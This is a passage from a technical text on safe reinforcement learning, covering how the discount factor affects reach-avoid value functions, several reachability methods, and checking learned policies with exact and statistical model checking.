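As in other discounted objectives, γ can be read as the probability of surviving each step, and the update is a contraction. An agent can learn the update's fixed point from samples, and this fixed point approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

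A low γ can make a state look safe even when a crash is unavoidable. Let ℓ be −1 before a crash and 1 after it, and suppose an unavoidable crash is n steps away. The equation then gives V = 2γⁿ − 1. A positive V marks the state as unsafe, but V is positive only if γⁿ is above 1/2. This holds for crashes up to 13 steps ahead at γ = 0.95, 68 at 0.99 and 6,931 at 0.9999. Training therefore often starts with a lower γ, which makes learning stable, and raises it towards 1. How far to raise it depends on how early the system has to react, which an engineer can often estimate for a braking car or a falling robot.

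Several papers from 2026 try to avoid this trade-off. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that earlier discounted versions change the meaning of reachability, and proposes a contraction that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Its experimental results agreed closely with those of conventional undiscounted solvers.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) doesn't need a discount, because it solves a finite-horizon problem backwards from a fixed final time. It includes an optional discount γ to encourage earlier arrival. This multiplies each ℓ by a power of γ, which can't change the sign of ℓ. In the example above, the value would be γⁿ, which is small for a distant crash but always positive.

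*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the discounted probability of arriving safely is positive in exactly the same states as the undiscounted one, because γᴺ is positive for any finite number of steps N. A discounted value can therefore show which states give a policy any chance of success, but not how large that chance is.

### Checking the learned policy

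A model checker can test a learned policy without discounting, just as it can test a planner's. The 2018 experiments by Hahn and colleagues include an example called "deferred", in which the agent chooses once, at the start, between actions a and b. Action a leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a place where the formula fails, while action b leads through a chain with no accepting transitions to a place where the formula holds. The true probability of satisfying the formula is therefore 0 for a and 1 for b.

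The agent trained for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each of several values of ζ. When ζ was low, it rated the two actions equally and chose between them at random, and the model checker gave this policy a probability of 0.5. As ζ approached 1, the agent began to prefer b, and the checked probability jumped to 1. The agent's estimate for a kept falling after that and reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. The policy was therefore right while one of the learned values was still wrong, and the learned values alone would not have shown when the policy became right.

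Checking the learned policy requires the model that the agent did not have. As Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the problem, a model checker takes a finite model with all its transition probabilities. Most such tools also have to store the complete state space in memory, as Andriushchenko and colleagues note. Fixing the policy helps, because the tool then only has to explore the states that this policy can reach. But anyone with the full model of a small system could compute the best policy directly, so the check is most useful for testing learning algorithms and for systems too large to optimise but small enough to check under one policy.

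When only a simulator is available, the alternative is statistical model checking, which runs the policy many times and counts how often it succeeds. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, however large the system is. But every run has to stop at some point, and a run that hasn't reached the goal by then might have reached it later. In the one-state example with p = 10⁻⁶, runs of 1,000 steps would give an estimate of about 0.001, although the true probability is 1.
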